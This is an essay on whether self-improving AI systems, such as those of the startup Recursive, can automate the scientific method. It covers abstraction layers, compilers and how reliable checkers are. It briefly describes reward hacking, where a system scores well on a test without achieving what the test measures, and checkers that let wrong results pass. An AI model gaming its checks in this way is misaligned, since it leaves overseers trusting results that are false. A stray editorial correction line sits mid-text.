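# Automating the scientific method with self-improving AI: the abstraction-layer argument and where it works best

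## The claim that AI can carry out the scientific method

In automated research, AI systems do scientific work from start to finish. They come up with an idea worth testing, test it, evaluate the result, and use it to choose what to test next. Computers have helped with parts of this work for decades, by analysing data or running simulations. Some AI researchers now believe that machines can take over the whole cycle, first in AI research and then in every other science.

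In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Richard Socher (2026), a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks that process language, divides research in almost every field into three steps: ideation, implementation and validation. He expects AI to perform all three. It would start with AI research, where an experiment is a program that a computer can run at once. The same system would then move on to physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and economics, and eventually direct a physical laboratory to answer questions that neither existing data nor a simulation can settle. Engineers would become managers of an AI that does the detailed work. He calls this system the Eureka machine. In *The Eureka Machine*, a book published in September, Socher (2026) predicts a century's worth of breakthroughs within a decade.

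Socher runs Recursive, a company that he and seven co-founders set up to build the machine. Investors put $650 million into Recursive on this claim, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* pointed out that the company had published no technical results when it announced the funding in May 2026. By July it had set records on three AI benchmarks, and that month it also signed a large deal for computing power. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Socher promised that closing the loop properly would "automate the scientific method itself". *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) describes four prominent researchers who left Google with the same aim of automating the experimental cycle.

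These systems build on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Learning to do this enables the models to answer questions, write code and work through problems in words. Developers improve them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, to work towards a goal over many steps, reading the result of each step before taking the next.

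Socher thinks the time has come because "AI is code and AI can code now", which GV, one of the two lead investors, presents as the company's core thesis in its statement *Recursive Superintelligence*. Programs prepare an AI system's data, define its network, run its training and connect the finished model to its tools. An agent that can write such programs can therefore change the process that produced it. Socher says AI became able to work on code for long stretches in the six to eight months before July 2026.

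Carrying out the scientific method takes more than writing code, which is only the implementation step. An agent may write excellent code without knowing which change is worth trying or whether the change helped. Training also produces the model's weights, an enormous table of numbers that nobody writes by hand, so the effect of most changes is known only after somebody pays for a training run. Outside computing, the thing under study is rarely code.

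Socher separates automated research from recursive self-improvement. In automated research, an AI system runs the research loop on another target, such as a small language model that trains in five minutes. Recursive self-improvement would require a system to find its own weaknesses and change its own training and tools to produce a successor that does research better. Recursive's benchmark results are examples of automated research. Schlak (2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that the company's co-founder Jeff Clune puts the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

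### A shortage of researchers

Socher takes his motive from Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist who wrote *Solaris*. In his 1964 non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae*, Lem argued that the exponential growth of science must eventually stall for lack of people. New specialties multiply faster than researchers, so fewer people work on each one. Utopia or Dystopia's *Summa Technologiae, or why the trouble with science is religion* follows the argument to the point where every human being would have to become a scientist to keep up, and even that would not be enough. Some directions then go unexplored, and nobody can tell beforehand which of them would have been fruitful.

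Lem saw a second limit in the individual brain. Past what he called the "information barrier", people can no longer interpret the volume of new knowledge or act on it well. Recursive's co-founder Tim Rocktäschel cites this version. Lem proposed automating cognition. *The Book No One Read* (Lee Billings, Nautilus, 2014) explains that Lem thought humanity would then have to yield its agency to minds it cannot fully understand in order to keep control of its fate.

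Economists have since measured something similar. In *A golden age of science is coming*, Smith (2026) recalls studies suggesting that science needs ever more people to sustain even a fraction of its old pace. In the best known of them, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Lem worried about breadth, while the chip figures concern the growing number of researchers needed for each step along a single path. Cheap artificial researchers would help with both problems.

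All of this shows why people might want a Eureka machine, but not whether anyone can build one. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem compared his book to a climbing guide, whose author does not claim that every climber will reach every peak. Critics find today's enthusiasts less careful. Ball (2026), in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, sees behind the development of AI a "fever dream of techno-utopianism" borrowed from science fiction. Lem also worried that spectacular victories in one area would absorb everyone's attention and hide other opportunities that might be worth more. If AI research systems go furthest where answers are easy to check, they could draw money and talent there whether or not those areas hold the most valuable questions.

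### One trip round the loop

GV names new battery chemistries among the later targets for Recursive's machine, and they are a good example of what each step of the scientific method requires. A battery's electrolyte is the liquid that carries lithium ions between its two electrodes. It is usually a lithium salt dissolved in a blend of solvents. Suppose a group wants an electrolyte that lets a battery survive more fast charges.

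Ideation includes choosing both the question and the answer to try. Someone has to decide that fast charging matters more than cold-weather performance or cost, learn what others have already tried, and settle on a candidate. Picking three solvents from a shelf of 20 gives 1,140 blends, and adding one of 50 additives raises that to 57,000, before anyone varies the proportions. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of choosing well among such options, given what each trial costs.

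Implementation turns the idea into something testable. A chemist weighs out the ingredients in a sealed box of dry argon, because traces of water spoil the mixture. The chemist then fills one batch of small test cells with the new electrolyte and a second batch with the old one for comparison, and programs the equipment that will charge and discharge them all.

Validation tests whether the idea holds. At one hour to charge and one to discharge, 500 cycles take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The group must then judge whether the new cells outlasted the old ones by more than the usual variation within a batch, and whether something other than the additive, such as a drier bottle of solvent, explains the gap. The group uses what it learns in designing the next recipe. In the same 1,000 hours, a single computer could run 12,000 of the five-minute training experiments that Recursive used to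 try out its system, not counting startup time. That difference largely explains why Socher wants to begin with AI.

Both halves of his claim are older than language models. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would therefore design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument concerns recursive self-improvement and assumes that the first such machine already exists. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described a working research loop, the robot scientist Adam, in *The Automation of Science*. Adam studied baker's yeast, which biochemists knew must have certain enzymes without knowing which genes code for them. Its software inferred candidate genes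 from a logical model of yeast metabolism. Its robotics then grew strains that lacked those genes, with and without nutrients that ought to make up for the loss, and its statistical routines compared the growth curves. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and King's group confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. Adam completed the whole loop, but people had supplied the model of metabolism, the form of every hypothesis and the only type of experiment it could run.

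### The argument in five premises

Laid out in order, the case for automating all of science runs as follows.

1. Research is a loop of ideation, implementation and validation, in which each result informs the next idea. The discussion below tests this.
2. AI can perform each of the three steps. The sections on mathematics, software and AI research test this field by field.
3. Replacing a manual step with a learned one has repeatedly brought gains. Socher's example is language processing, where linguists once told programs which features of a sentence mattered, until neural networks learned the features from text. Researchers then designed the networks by hand, and later the prompts. Speaking to Thought Economics, he called self-improvement the next and "maybe last" level. The section on abstraction layers asks whether this series, and the longer one from machine code to plain English, extends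 to research.
4. People can turn a system that is good at AI research on other sciences. The sections on simulation and automated laboratories, and on large physical systems, test this.
5. Progress is fastest where someone can verify the results. In Socher's words, "Anything you can simulate, you can verify". The section on cheap and reliable checks explains why this should be so, and the sections on particular fields show how far it holds.

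The argument depends most on premise 4. Success in AI research, where the experiment is a program, is by itself only weak evidence of success in chemistry, where the experiment is a row of cells on a shelf. Premise 5 can be used to predict both where automation will advance quickly and where it will stall.

### Does science fit the loop?

For premise 1, Socher relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists propose theories and try hard to refute them, and that the theories that withstand testing beat their rivals, much as organisms do under natural selection. Clune similarly describes scientists looking at the data, asking whether they support the hypothesis, and selecting the next experiment. Popper's account is useful on validation but offers little on ideation, because in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he left the question of how anyone arrives at a theory to psychology.

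Testing is also more complicated than the scheme suggests because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906, an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. When cells with the new electrolyte fail early, the cause may be the additive, the water content, or a leaking seal, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

Some of what scientists do seems to fall outside the three steps, such as choosing problems, building instruments, forming new concepts, repeating one another's experiments and persuading their colleagues. A defender of premise 1 can reply that each of these is a loop of its own. For example, someone proposes an instrument, builds it, and checks whether it measures what it should. Whether this reply works depends on the particular case.

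 [Correction: the preceding sentence is a drafting slip and should be deleted.]

The reply is sound, and the premise correctly describes the form that research takes. But the premise establishes less than it seems to, because a loop can take anywhere from an afternoon to a career, and its final test can range from one that everybody accepts to one that nobody can state.

Instrument design fits the loop well. Around 2010, Jeff Dahn's group at Dalhousie University in Canada built battery chargers precise enough to detect the tiny share of charge that a lithium cell loses on each cycle. Researchers could then rank electrolytes after weeks of cycling, without waiting years for the cells to wear out. An engineer designing such a charger has a clear way to check it, which is to compare its readings with a known standard. The chargers' main benefit was to speed up other researchers' loops.

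New concepts fit far less well. In ordinary lithium-ion cells, some of the electrolyte breaks down on the first charge, and the products form a thin film that lets lithium ions through and limits further breakdown. The chemist Emanuel Peled described such a film in 1979 and named it the solid electrolyte interphase. With that concept, chemists could look for liquids that break down in a useful way. A loop that scored candidates only by how little they react with the electrode, which would otherwise be a sensible criterion, would have marked those liquids down however many candidates it tried. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), argued that most science solves puzzles within a shared framework, and that the framework occasionally changes, along with the standards for a good answer. Premise 1 describes the puzzle-solving well. A change of framework can still be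 called a loop, but it is tested by whether later research goes better, so a machine has very little to learn from in the meantime.

Choosing problems raises a similar difficulty. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June 2026 that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into tasks by itself. He said that today's models could not do this and that people still decided which part of the code the AI should improve. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, survey systems that link reading, hypotheses, experiments and analysis through repeated feedback, which is Socher's loop divided into smaller steps. They nonetheless expect people to remain central to problem framing, critical judgment and accountability. Better models may well learn to frame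 problems, but accountability concerns who answers for the outcome, and whether a battery ought to be cheap, long-lived or safe in a fire depends on what its users want.

Repeating an experiment is part of validation, and Recursive's system does some of it. It checks whether a gain exceeds random variation, and it looks for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without achieving what the test should measure. Independent validation is harder to achieve. A second laboratory can catch a contaminated solvent or a badly designed test that the first one missed, but many copies of one model that rely on the same checker may share a blind spot. Recursive asked Nvidia to help check its results on programs for graphics chips. Yang regards verification as the "real gap" on the way to autonomous systems, because the loop may stop after one turn if an AI cannot tell whether its own work is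 good.

How hard it is to persuade people of a result depends on the kind of evidence the field can offer. Mathematicians need little convincing that a conclusion follows once a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has accepted the argument, though they may still question whether the theorem matters. A battery maker will want to test its own cells on its own equipment before it changes a production line, whether a person or an AI came up with the recipe.

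## What an abstraction layer is, and whether automated research is one

According to Premise 3, automating manual work should be beneficial in research because it has repeatedly been beneficial before. Two histories support this argument. In the first, programmers moved step by step from machine code towards plain English. In the second, which Socher tells, AI researchers handed one part of their work after another to systems that learn.

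### From machine code to English

A processor can run only machine code, which is a string of numbers. The first row below shows the twelve bytes, written in base 16, that make an Intel processor add up a list of readings.

| Level | The same task |
|---|---|
| Machine code | `31 C0 03 07 48 83 C7 04 FF CE 75 F6` |
| Python | `total = sum(readings)` |
| English | Add up the readings. |

Early programmers wrote numbers like these by hand. Assembly language then gave each instruction a short name, so that the bytes 03 07 became `add eax, [rdi]`, which adds the number stored at an address to the running total. Programmers still had to decide where to keep the total, how far apart the readings sat in memory and when to stop.

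FORTRAN took over most of those decisions and let scientists write formulas. Thirteen people at IBM created it between 1954 and 1957, according to *The empire that its creator repudiated* (2026), and by the mid-1980s every major weather forecast ran on it. C, which appeared in the early 1970s, made it practical to move a whole operating system from one kind of processor to another. Python, released in 1991, also manages the computer's memory for the programmer.

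These languages save typing and also prevent some errors. The machine code in the table fails on an empty list because it subtracts one from a count of zero and keeps reading into memory that holds other data. Its total also wraps round without warning once it passes about 2.1 billion. The Python line has neither fault, and people can write it without knowing that such faults exist.

The English version leaves open a new question of whether to count failed readings. Many instruments record −999 when a sensor fails. Python adds those entries in with the rest, which is wrong but predictable. Anyone given the instruction in English has to decide what to do with them, and a language model might drop them, keep them or ask.

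Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on machine-checked proofs about software, applies the programming series to AI in *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* (2026). He recalls a 1962 conference report whose writer, discussing the first high-level languages, noted with some scepticism the idea that "managers can now do their own programming". The level at which people program has risen ever since, so Chlipala thinks another step up should surprise nobody. He expects ordinary code to become a throwaway by-product, as machine code is today. He thinks specifications, rather than English, will take its place. A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do, written in a formal language.

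### Socher's series

Socher's own series stays within AI. He told Thought Economics that when he was a doctoral student at Stanford, his colleagues wrote papers about beautiful statistical models but spent most of their programming time on features. These were the properties of a text that they fed into the models, such as whether a word begins with a capital letter. Once neural networks took over this work, researchers turned to designing the networks' architectures, or internal layouts. Socher calls this stage "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the standard way to train a network through many small corrections.

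When each task had its own architecture, progress on one did little for the rest. Socher's group therefore trained a single model on ten language tasks, including translation and summarisation, by turning each into a question about some text. Reviewers rejected the paper, but Socher says it inspired some of the people behind the early GPT models. Researchers could now steer one general model with written prompts. They still improve that model largely by hand, and Socher wants to automate that work next.

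The record is more mixed than the series suggests. Learning did replace hand-made features, but architecture engineering ended because most of the field settled on the transformer, a design eight researchers published in 2017. Researchers had already written programs that search for architectures, but no design found that way has displaced the transformer. Socher himself notes that even a unified architecture involves many manual processes.

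The two histories also support different conclusions. Learned features won because researchers could score them by comparing how many mistakes each system made on text it had not seen before. A compiler, which translates a language such as FORTRAN or C into machine code, must instead preserve the meaning of what the programmer wrote. Socher's history gives some reason to think that machines will outdo people at design work where a trustworthy score exists. The history of compilers helps explain when people can stop looking at the details. Automated research would need both a trustworthy score and the conditions that let people stop looking at the details.

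### What makes a layer

An abstraction layer is a level at which people state what they want while something beneath it reliably works out the details. Three conditions have to hold:

- People have a clear way to state what they want.
- The translation into details preserves the meaning of that statement.
- People seldom need to look beneath the layer, even when something goes wrong.

A C compiler does well on all three. A published standard defines what the language's constructs mean, and the compiler produces machine code that behaves accordingly. Many C programmers go years without reading any machine code. When a program goes wrong, they look for the mistake in their own source code, and it is nearly always there.

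Computer scientists use abstraction to be precise, though the word can suggest vagueness. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of the study of correct programs, wrote in *The Humble Programmer* (1972) that the purpose of abstracting is to create "a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise". *A position paper on Software Reliability* compares a specification to a "logical firewall between user and implementor". Users may rely only on the stated properties, and implementors may achieve them however they like.

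For some compilers, the preservation of meaning is a theorem. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler, together with a proof that a proof assistant has checked. Let B(S) be the set of behaviours that the C language allows for a source program S. A behaviour here is whatever an outside observer could notice: the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it stops. Suppose that CompCert translates S into assembly code T, and that S never does anything the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. Then

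B(T) ⊆ B(S)

In words, the compiled program can do only what the source program allowed. The proof covers all such programs, including those nobody has written yet. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested the proof's worth in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by feeding randomly generated programs to a range of compilers. They found more than 325 new bugs. A few were in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but in six years of processor time they found no case in which the proved part produced wrong code.

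The theorem relates T to S, but it doesn't establish whether S was the program its author needed. If the author forgot to handle failed sensors, the program CompCert produces will have the same mistake.

Few layers are backed by a theorem, and even good ones sometimes fail. Joel Spolsky (2002) wrote in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." One of his examples is SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Users describe the records they want, and the database works out how to find them. But on some systems, a query that requires a=b, b=c and a=c runs dramatically faster than one that requires only a=b and b=c, although both return the same results. A user with a slow query then has to study how the database ran it. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save people time working but not time learning.

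Other programmers thought that he had overstated the case. *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a reply published four days later, compared an abstraction to a specification, which can suit a purpose badly but cannot itself fail; only the implementation can. A passage in Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* called the law "overly dogmatic", because software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers gives the same answers whatever the processor does. Both replies help to separate leaks that affect only speed from leaks that affect meaning. The SQL example is of the first kind, because the answer stays right. Leaks of that kind would make a research system waste money, while leaks of the second kind would make it report false results.

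### The argument by analogy

The case for treating automated research as the next layer then runs as follows.

1. Programming has moved up through a series of layers.
2. Each move made people much more productive.
3. Language models make English the next layer, because people state what they want and the model works out the code.
4. Putting a research question to an AI system is the same kind of act as asking it for a program.
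5. Automated research will therefore become a layer too, and scientists will work above it.

Programming has moved up through layers of abstraction. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas remarked that "automatic programming" had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time (quoted in Brooks 1986, *No Silver Bullet*). In the 1940s the phrase described a program that punched the right holes in a paper tape when someone entered a short code. Later it described FORTRAN. Each time, people went on programming, in a better language. If research follows the same pattern, scientists will go on doing research, with fewer details to settle.

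Parnas argued that automatic programming could not rescue the software for a proposed American missile defence system, because nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a trustworthy specification. Scientists at the start of a project are often in a similar position.

The productivity gains from high-level languages may not repeat. Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, credited these languages with at least a fivefold improvement. He divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from clumsy tools, and essential ones, which come from working out what the software should do. A new language removes only accidental difficulties. If these take up a share *a* of the work, removing them all makes the job 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. Brooks doubted that accidental difficulties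 still took up that much of the work.

The same calculation applies to research. If implementation takes 60 percent of a project's time, instant implementation makes the project 2.5 times as fast. In the electrolyte example, a week of preparation might come before six weeks of charging and discharging. A machine that prepared everything instantly would shorten each round from seven weeks to six.

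Brooks thought the hard part of software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". He believed clients could not completely specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it. He allowed exceptions, such as sorting programs, which software could already generate from a description of the problem. In these cases, a few numbers describe the problem, there are many ways to solve it, and experts have worked out rules for choosing between them. He could not see how the approach would extend to ordinary software.

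Language models have weakened this argument. Brooks assumed that tools help people express a design but not arrive at one. A model can suggest requirements, point out cases the client forgot, and build a prototype in minutes, and Brooks himself recommended rapid prototyping as one remedy. AI can therefore help with the essential difficulties. How much of that work it can take over is an empirical question that arguments from older programming languages can't settle.

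English is a more doubtful candidate for a layer. Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, pointed out that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can give both the person and the machine more to do, rather than just shifting a fixed amount of work between them. He thought that mathematics advanced when scholars such as Viète and Descartes replaced words with symbols, after which schoolchildren could solve problems that had once required genius. Formal symbols rule out many kinds of nonsense, whereas ordinary language, in his view, mostly makes it easy to produce statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

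Chlipala makes a similar objection to current tools that generate programs from written requirements. Some of them use a template with fixed keywords: WHILE stock of a product remains, WHEN a customer presses its button, WHEN the customer inserts payment equal to its cost, the vending machine SHALL dispense one. The keywords have exact meanings, but the phrases between them are ordinary English, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers a customer who inserts too much money, or who pays before pressing the button. The tools often expand such requirements into more detailed ones, which people then have to read closely to catch misunderstandings.

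Dijkstra suspected, wrongly, that machines people could program in their native language would be as hard to build as to use. People now get working programs from English requests every day, though usually through conversation. They ask, look at the result, notice what they forgot to mention and ask again, as clients have always done with human programmers. This is an effective way to delegate, but the client has to keep checking the results, and an exact statement of what the client wanted may never exist.

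The analogy is weakest when it is extended from programs to research questions. A C program already specifies what its machine code must do, and the compiler only has to translate it. The question of which electrolyte survives the most fast charges does not contain its answer, so even a perfect translator could not extract it. Answering it requires a search, and the result depends on how lithium and solvents behave.

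A defender of the analogy can reply that asking for a program also starts a search. "Sort this list as fast as possible" leaves the method open but defines success. Some research questions do the same. A mathematician can state a theorem exactly, and a chemist can ask for a cell that keeps 80 percent of its capacity after 1,000 fast charges. The test of success then serves as the source program, and the machine can search anywhere for an answer that passes. This reply saves the analogy for questions that come with a test, but not for research in which people don't yet know what to ask for. Battery chemists, for example, could not request a liquid that forms a protective film before they had the concept of such a film.

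### Can a layer give a different answer each time?

Another reason many programmers reject the comparison with compilers is that the same prompt can produce a different program on every run. Compilers have exact language definitions and decades of testing, and programmers can encounter only one or two compiler bugs in a whole career. A prompt leaves out most of the unusual cases, and a model sometimes fails to follow even the instructions that the prompt does contain.

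This objection combines two complaints, variation and error, which Chlipala separates in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* (2026). Database users save their queries and rarely care that the database may carry out the same query differently next week. He argues that a code generator may likewise produce a new program every time, as long as the specification is exact enough that any program meeting it will do. His test for this is to imagine your fiercest competitor writing the program and reading every clause in the way that suits you least. A machine-checked proof then confirms that the program meets the specification. Variation can even be useful, because a later run may find a faster program.

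CompCert already works partly like this. Its theorem requires only that the compiled program behave in one of the permitted ways, so the compiler is free to choose among them. A program that nobody has proved correct decides which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage slots. A second program, which has been proved correct, checks every proposed assignment and rejects the bad ones. Spolsky describes an older example from the internet. IP, the basic method of sending data between computers, may lose packets or deliver them out of order. TCP runs on top of IP, checks what has arrived and resends the missing pieces. This gives users a reliable connection even though IP is unreliable, but TCP can't maintain that connection if someone cuts the cable.

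Variation is sometimes harmful. Chlipala mentions the analysis of experimental data, where a second run should reproduce the first. He would require the system as a whole to give a single fixed answer but let its hidden parts vary. Choices that look harmless can also reveal secrets, for instance if the order of a program's answers depends on another user's data.

His solution depends on formal proof, which covers only what people can specify exactly. One reader of the LessWrong edition of *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* objected that language models can also act as checkers. They make more mistakes than a proof checker but can check far more kinds of work. This matters for research because much scientific work has no formal specification.

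Some arithmetic shows how much a checker can contribute. Dijkstra, in *Structured programming* (1969), considered a program with N parts, each of which is correct with probability *p*. The chance that the whole program works is at most

P = *p*^N

Grouping the parts into larger ones doesn't help, because *p*^(N/2) × *p*^(N/2) is still *p*^N. The same formula applies to an AI agent that takes N steps in a row, if every step has to be right. If each step is 99 percent reliable, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000.

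Now suppose a perfect checker examines each step, and the agent can make up to three independent attempts at it. A step fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.999999^100, or about 99.99 percent. The agent needs only about 1 percent more attempts than before, because most steps succeed the first time.

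The words "perfect" and "independent" carry much of that result. The last two rows of the table relax them one at a time.

| Setup | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| No checks | 37% |
| Perfect checker, up to three independent attempts | 99.99% |
| Three independent attempts, but the checker accepts one wrong result in ten | 90% |
| Perfect checker, but one step in 500 is of a kind that the agent always gets wrong | 82% |

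An imperfect checker is still useful, which supports the LessWrong reader. But for science, a 90 percent success rate with a leaky checker may be worse than 82 percent with a perfect one. With a perfect checker, the agent stops at the step it cannot do and people know it has failed, whereas the leaky one lets a tenth of the projects end in a wrong result that looks finished. A language model that checks a similar model's work may combine both problems, because the two share blind spots.

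The calculation makes unchecked agents look worse than real agents because it assumes that one wrong step ruins everything. Real agents often notice and repair an earlier mistake. Those that do have some means of checking, such as an error message or an implausible number, so they belong somewhere between the first row and the second.

Errors can also build up from one generation of a system to the next, which matters for the recursive self-improvement that Socher puts at the end of his series. Compilers are a rare case where people have solved this problem. CakeML is a verified compiler that can compile its own source code. Its theorem covers every program it compiles, including itself, so the compiled copy is correct, and so is any copy made with it. An AI system that redesigned itself would need a comparable statement of what each new version must preserve, and nobody can yet prove a statement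 like "does research better".

### The scientist as manager

Earlier layers did not put programmers out of work. In 1957, the year FORTRAN appeared, Dijkstra tried to enter "programmer" as his profession on his marriage certificate, and the Amsterdam authorities refused because no such profession existed. By 2023 the United States alone had about 1.9 million software developers and testers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. As programs took less labour to write, far more software became worth writing. Dijkstra observed in 1972 that as computers became a thousand times more powerful, people's ambitions for them grew in proportion. He still underestimated this effect. In the same lecture he described a future in which, before the end of the 1970s, programmers would build the hardest systems of the day with a few percent of the labour and almost without bugs. In 1986 Brooks was still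 writing about missed schedules and flawed products.

The work changed more than one would guess from the headcount. Analysts often used to draw a flowchart for other people to translate into assembly language, until compilers took over the translation. The Bureau still has a separate category for computer programmers, who mainly write and test code. It included only about 140,000 people in 2023, although changes in job titles partly explain the low number. Managers did not start writing FORTRAN, although some people in 1962 had expected them to. They did eventually get spreadsheets, which Brooks singled out as a tool that let people solve new problems without writing a program. Scientists learned to program because FORTRAN had made it easy enough to be worth their time.

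Socher hopes for a similar move upwards, in which engineers manage an AI. Some scientists already work this way. The head of a large laboratory chooses problems, raises money and reads drafts, and may not have run an experiment for years. If every doctoral student could direct a group of artificial researchers, many more people would work this way, and they might take on questions that nobody can afford to study today.

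Laboratory heads, however, learned their judgment at the bench. They can tell when a curve looks too smooth because they once produced a bad one themselves. Spolsky's point about learning applies here, because people who supervise a leaky layer need to understand what is beneath it, and they will get less practice as the layer improves. A manager with 100 tireless researchers also receives 100 sets of results, and becomes the slowest part of the loop unless something else can check them.

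The history of programming is reassuring for scientists only if automated research is an abstraction layer. FORTRAN and Python took over implementation and left people to decide what to build and whether the result was any good. Demand for those people grew because their decisions were still necessary. Socher claims that AI can also perform ideation and validation. If he is right, AI takes over much of the work that earlier layers left to people, and the growth in programming jobs is weak evidence about what will happen to scientists.

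Socher's own series includes a warning about this. In the talk he repeats an old joke from machine translation, "Whenever I fire a linguist, my accuracy goes up." For the most part, computer scientists, rather than the linguists who had supplied the features, became managers of the systems that learned them.

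## Why a cheap and reliable check makes automation work

Socher's fifth premise is that progress is fastest where someone can verify the results. Verification is the part of validation in which a checker takes a candidate result, such as a proof, a program or a new electrolyte, and accepts, rejects or scores it. If each check takes few resources, a machine can make many attempts and learn from them. If the check is also reliable, people can trust the results that pass.

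### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Time and cost of one check | Wrong results that pass | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Usually seconds to minutes of computing | Almost none | Whether the statement is the one people needed |
| Tests | Milliseconds to hours of computing | From 1.5% to 31% on one set of small programs | Every case that nobody wrote a test for |
| Statistical measurement | Minutes to years, plus materials and equipment | Often 5%, by convention | Hidden faults in the set-up, and other conditions |
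| Human judgment | Minutes to months of expert time | Varies with the expert and the field | Whatever the expert does not think of |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) classify proof checkers as oracles because a proof that passes is correct. The weak point is the statement being proved, which may omit a requirement that matters. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala gives the example of an email server that provably returns the right messages but may still reveal something about another user's inbox through its response time if nobody wrote a requirement about timing.

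Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often wrong programs pass the tests, using a benchmark of 164 small programming problems for which other researchers had later written a much more thorough set of tests. The original tests missed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o, a far stronger one, presumably because GPT-4o's mistakes are subtler.

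Statistical measurement has to separate a real effect from ordinary variation. Many fields accept a difference that chance alone would produce at most one time in 20, so if a chemist tests 300 useless additives, about 15 will pass. Cutting the rate of false passes from 5 percent to 0.1 percent takes only about 2.5 times as many cells, if the variation follows a bell curve and the chemist wants to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. But testing more cells won't correct for a systematic difference between batches, such as the new batch being made with drier solvent.

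People can judge qualities that nobody can define exactly, such as whether a theorem is interesting. Human judgment is slow, so developers increasingly use language models to imitate it. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight of these model judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93 percent of the correct answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones.

A check that is easy to run may still take a lot of work to prepare. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate software through the screen, notes that each task's instruction, starting state and scoring program must all agree, so the tasks are laborious to write by hand. Its developers automated the work and required each scoring program to reject the untouched starting state and accept a known finished one. They separately checked whether the program matched the instruction, since a bad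 checker can pass both tests.

### Finding an answer and checking it

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to find the two primes that multiply to give it. Weis (2026) lists both primes, each 135 digits long, in *RSA-896*. Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's language model, Claude, to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

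Checking the answer takes one multiplication. A modern processor multiplies two blocks of 64 binary digits in a single step, and each factor fills seven blocks, so the product needs 49 such steps and some additions, which take well under a millionth of a second. Anyone can do part of the check on paper. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which has the same last three digits as RSA-896. Among pairs of odd numbers that don't end in 5, about one wrong pair in 400 would also pass this shortened test, but none would pass the full multiplication.

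The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors grows with the size of the number. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a factoring program for graphics chips, takes 51 seconds on one fast chip to factor a 100-digit number and about 700 chip-hours to factor a 155-digit one. That is roughly 49,000 times the work, but checking the result by long multiplication takes only about 2.4 times as many steps.

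Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Some scientific hypotheses take longer to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that people can sometimes make checking easier by working in advance. Once a teacher has an answer key, or a programmer has a thorough set of tests, each further check takes almost no effort.

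### Many attempts

A cheap check makes guessing worthwhile. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one correct solution. A model that nearly always fails can therefore solve the problem, provided that a check can pick out the correct attempt.

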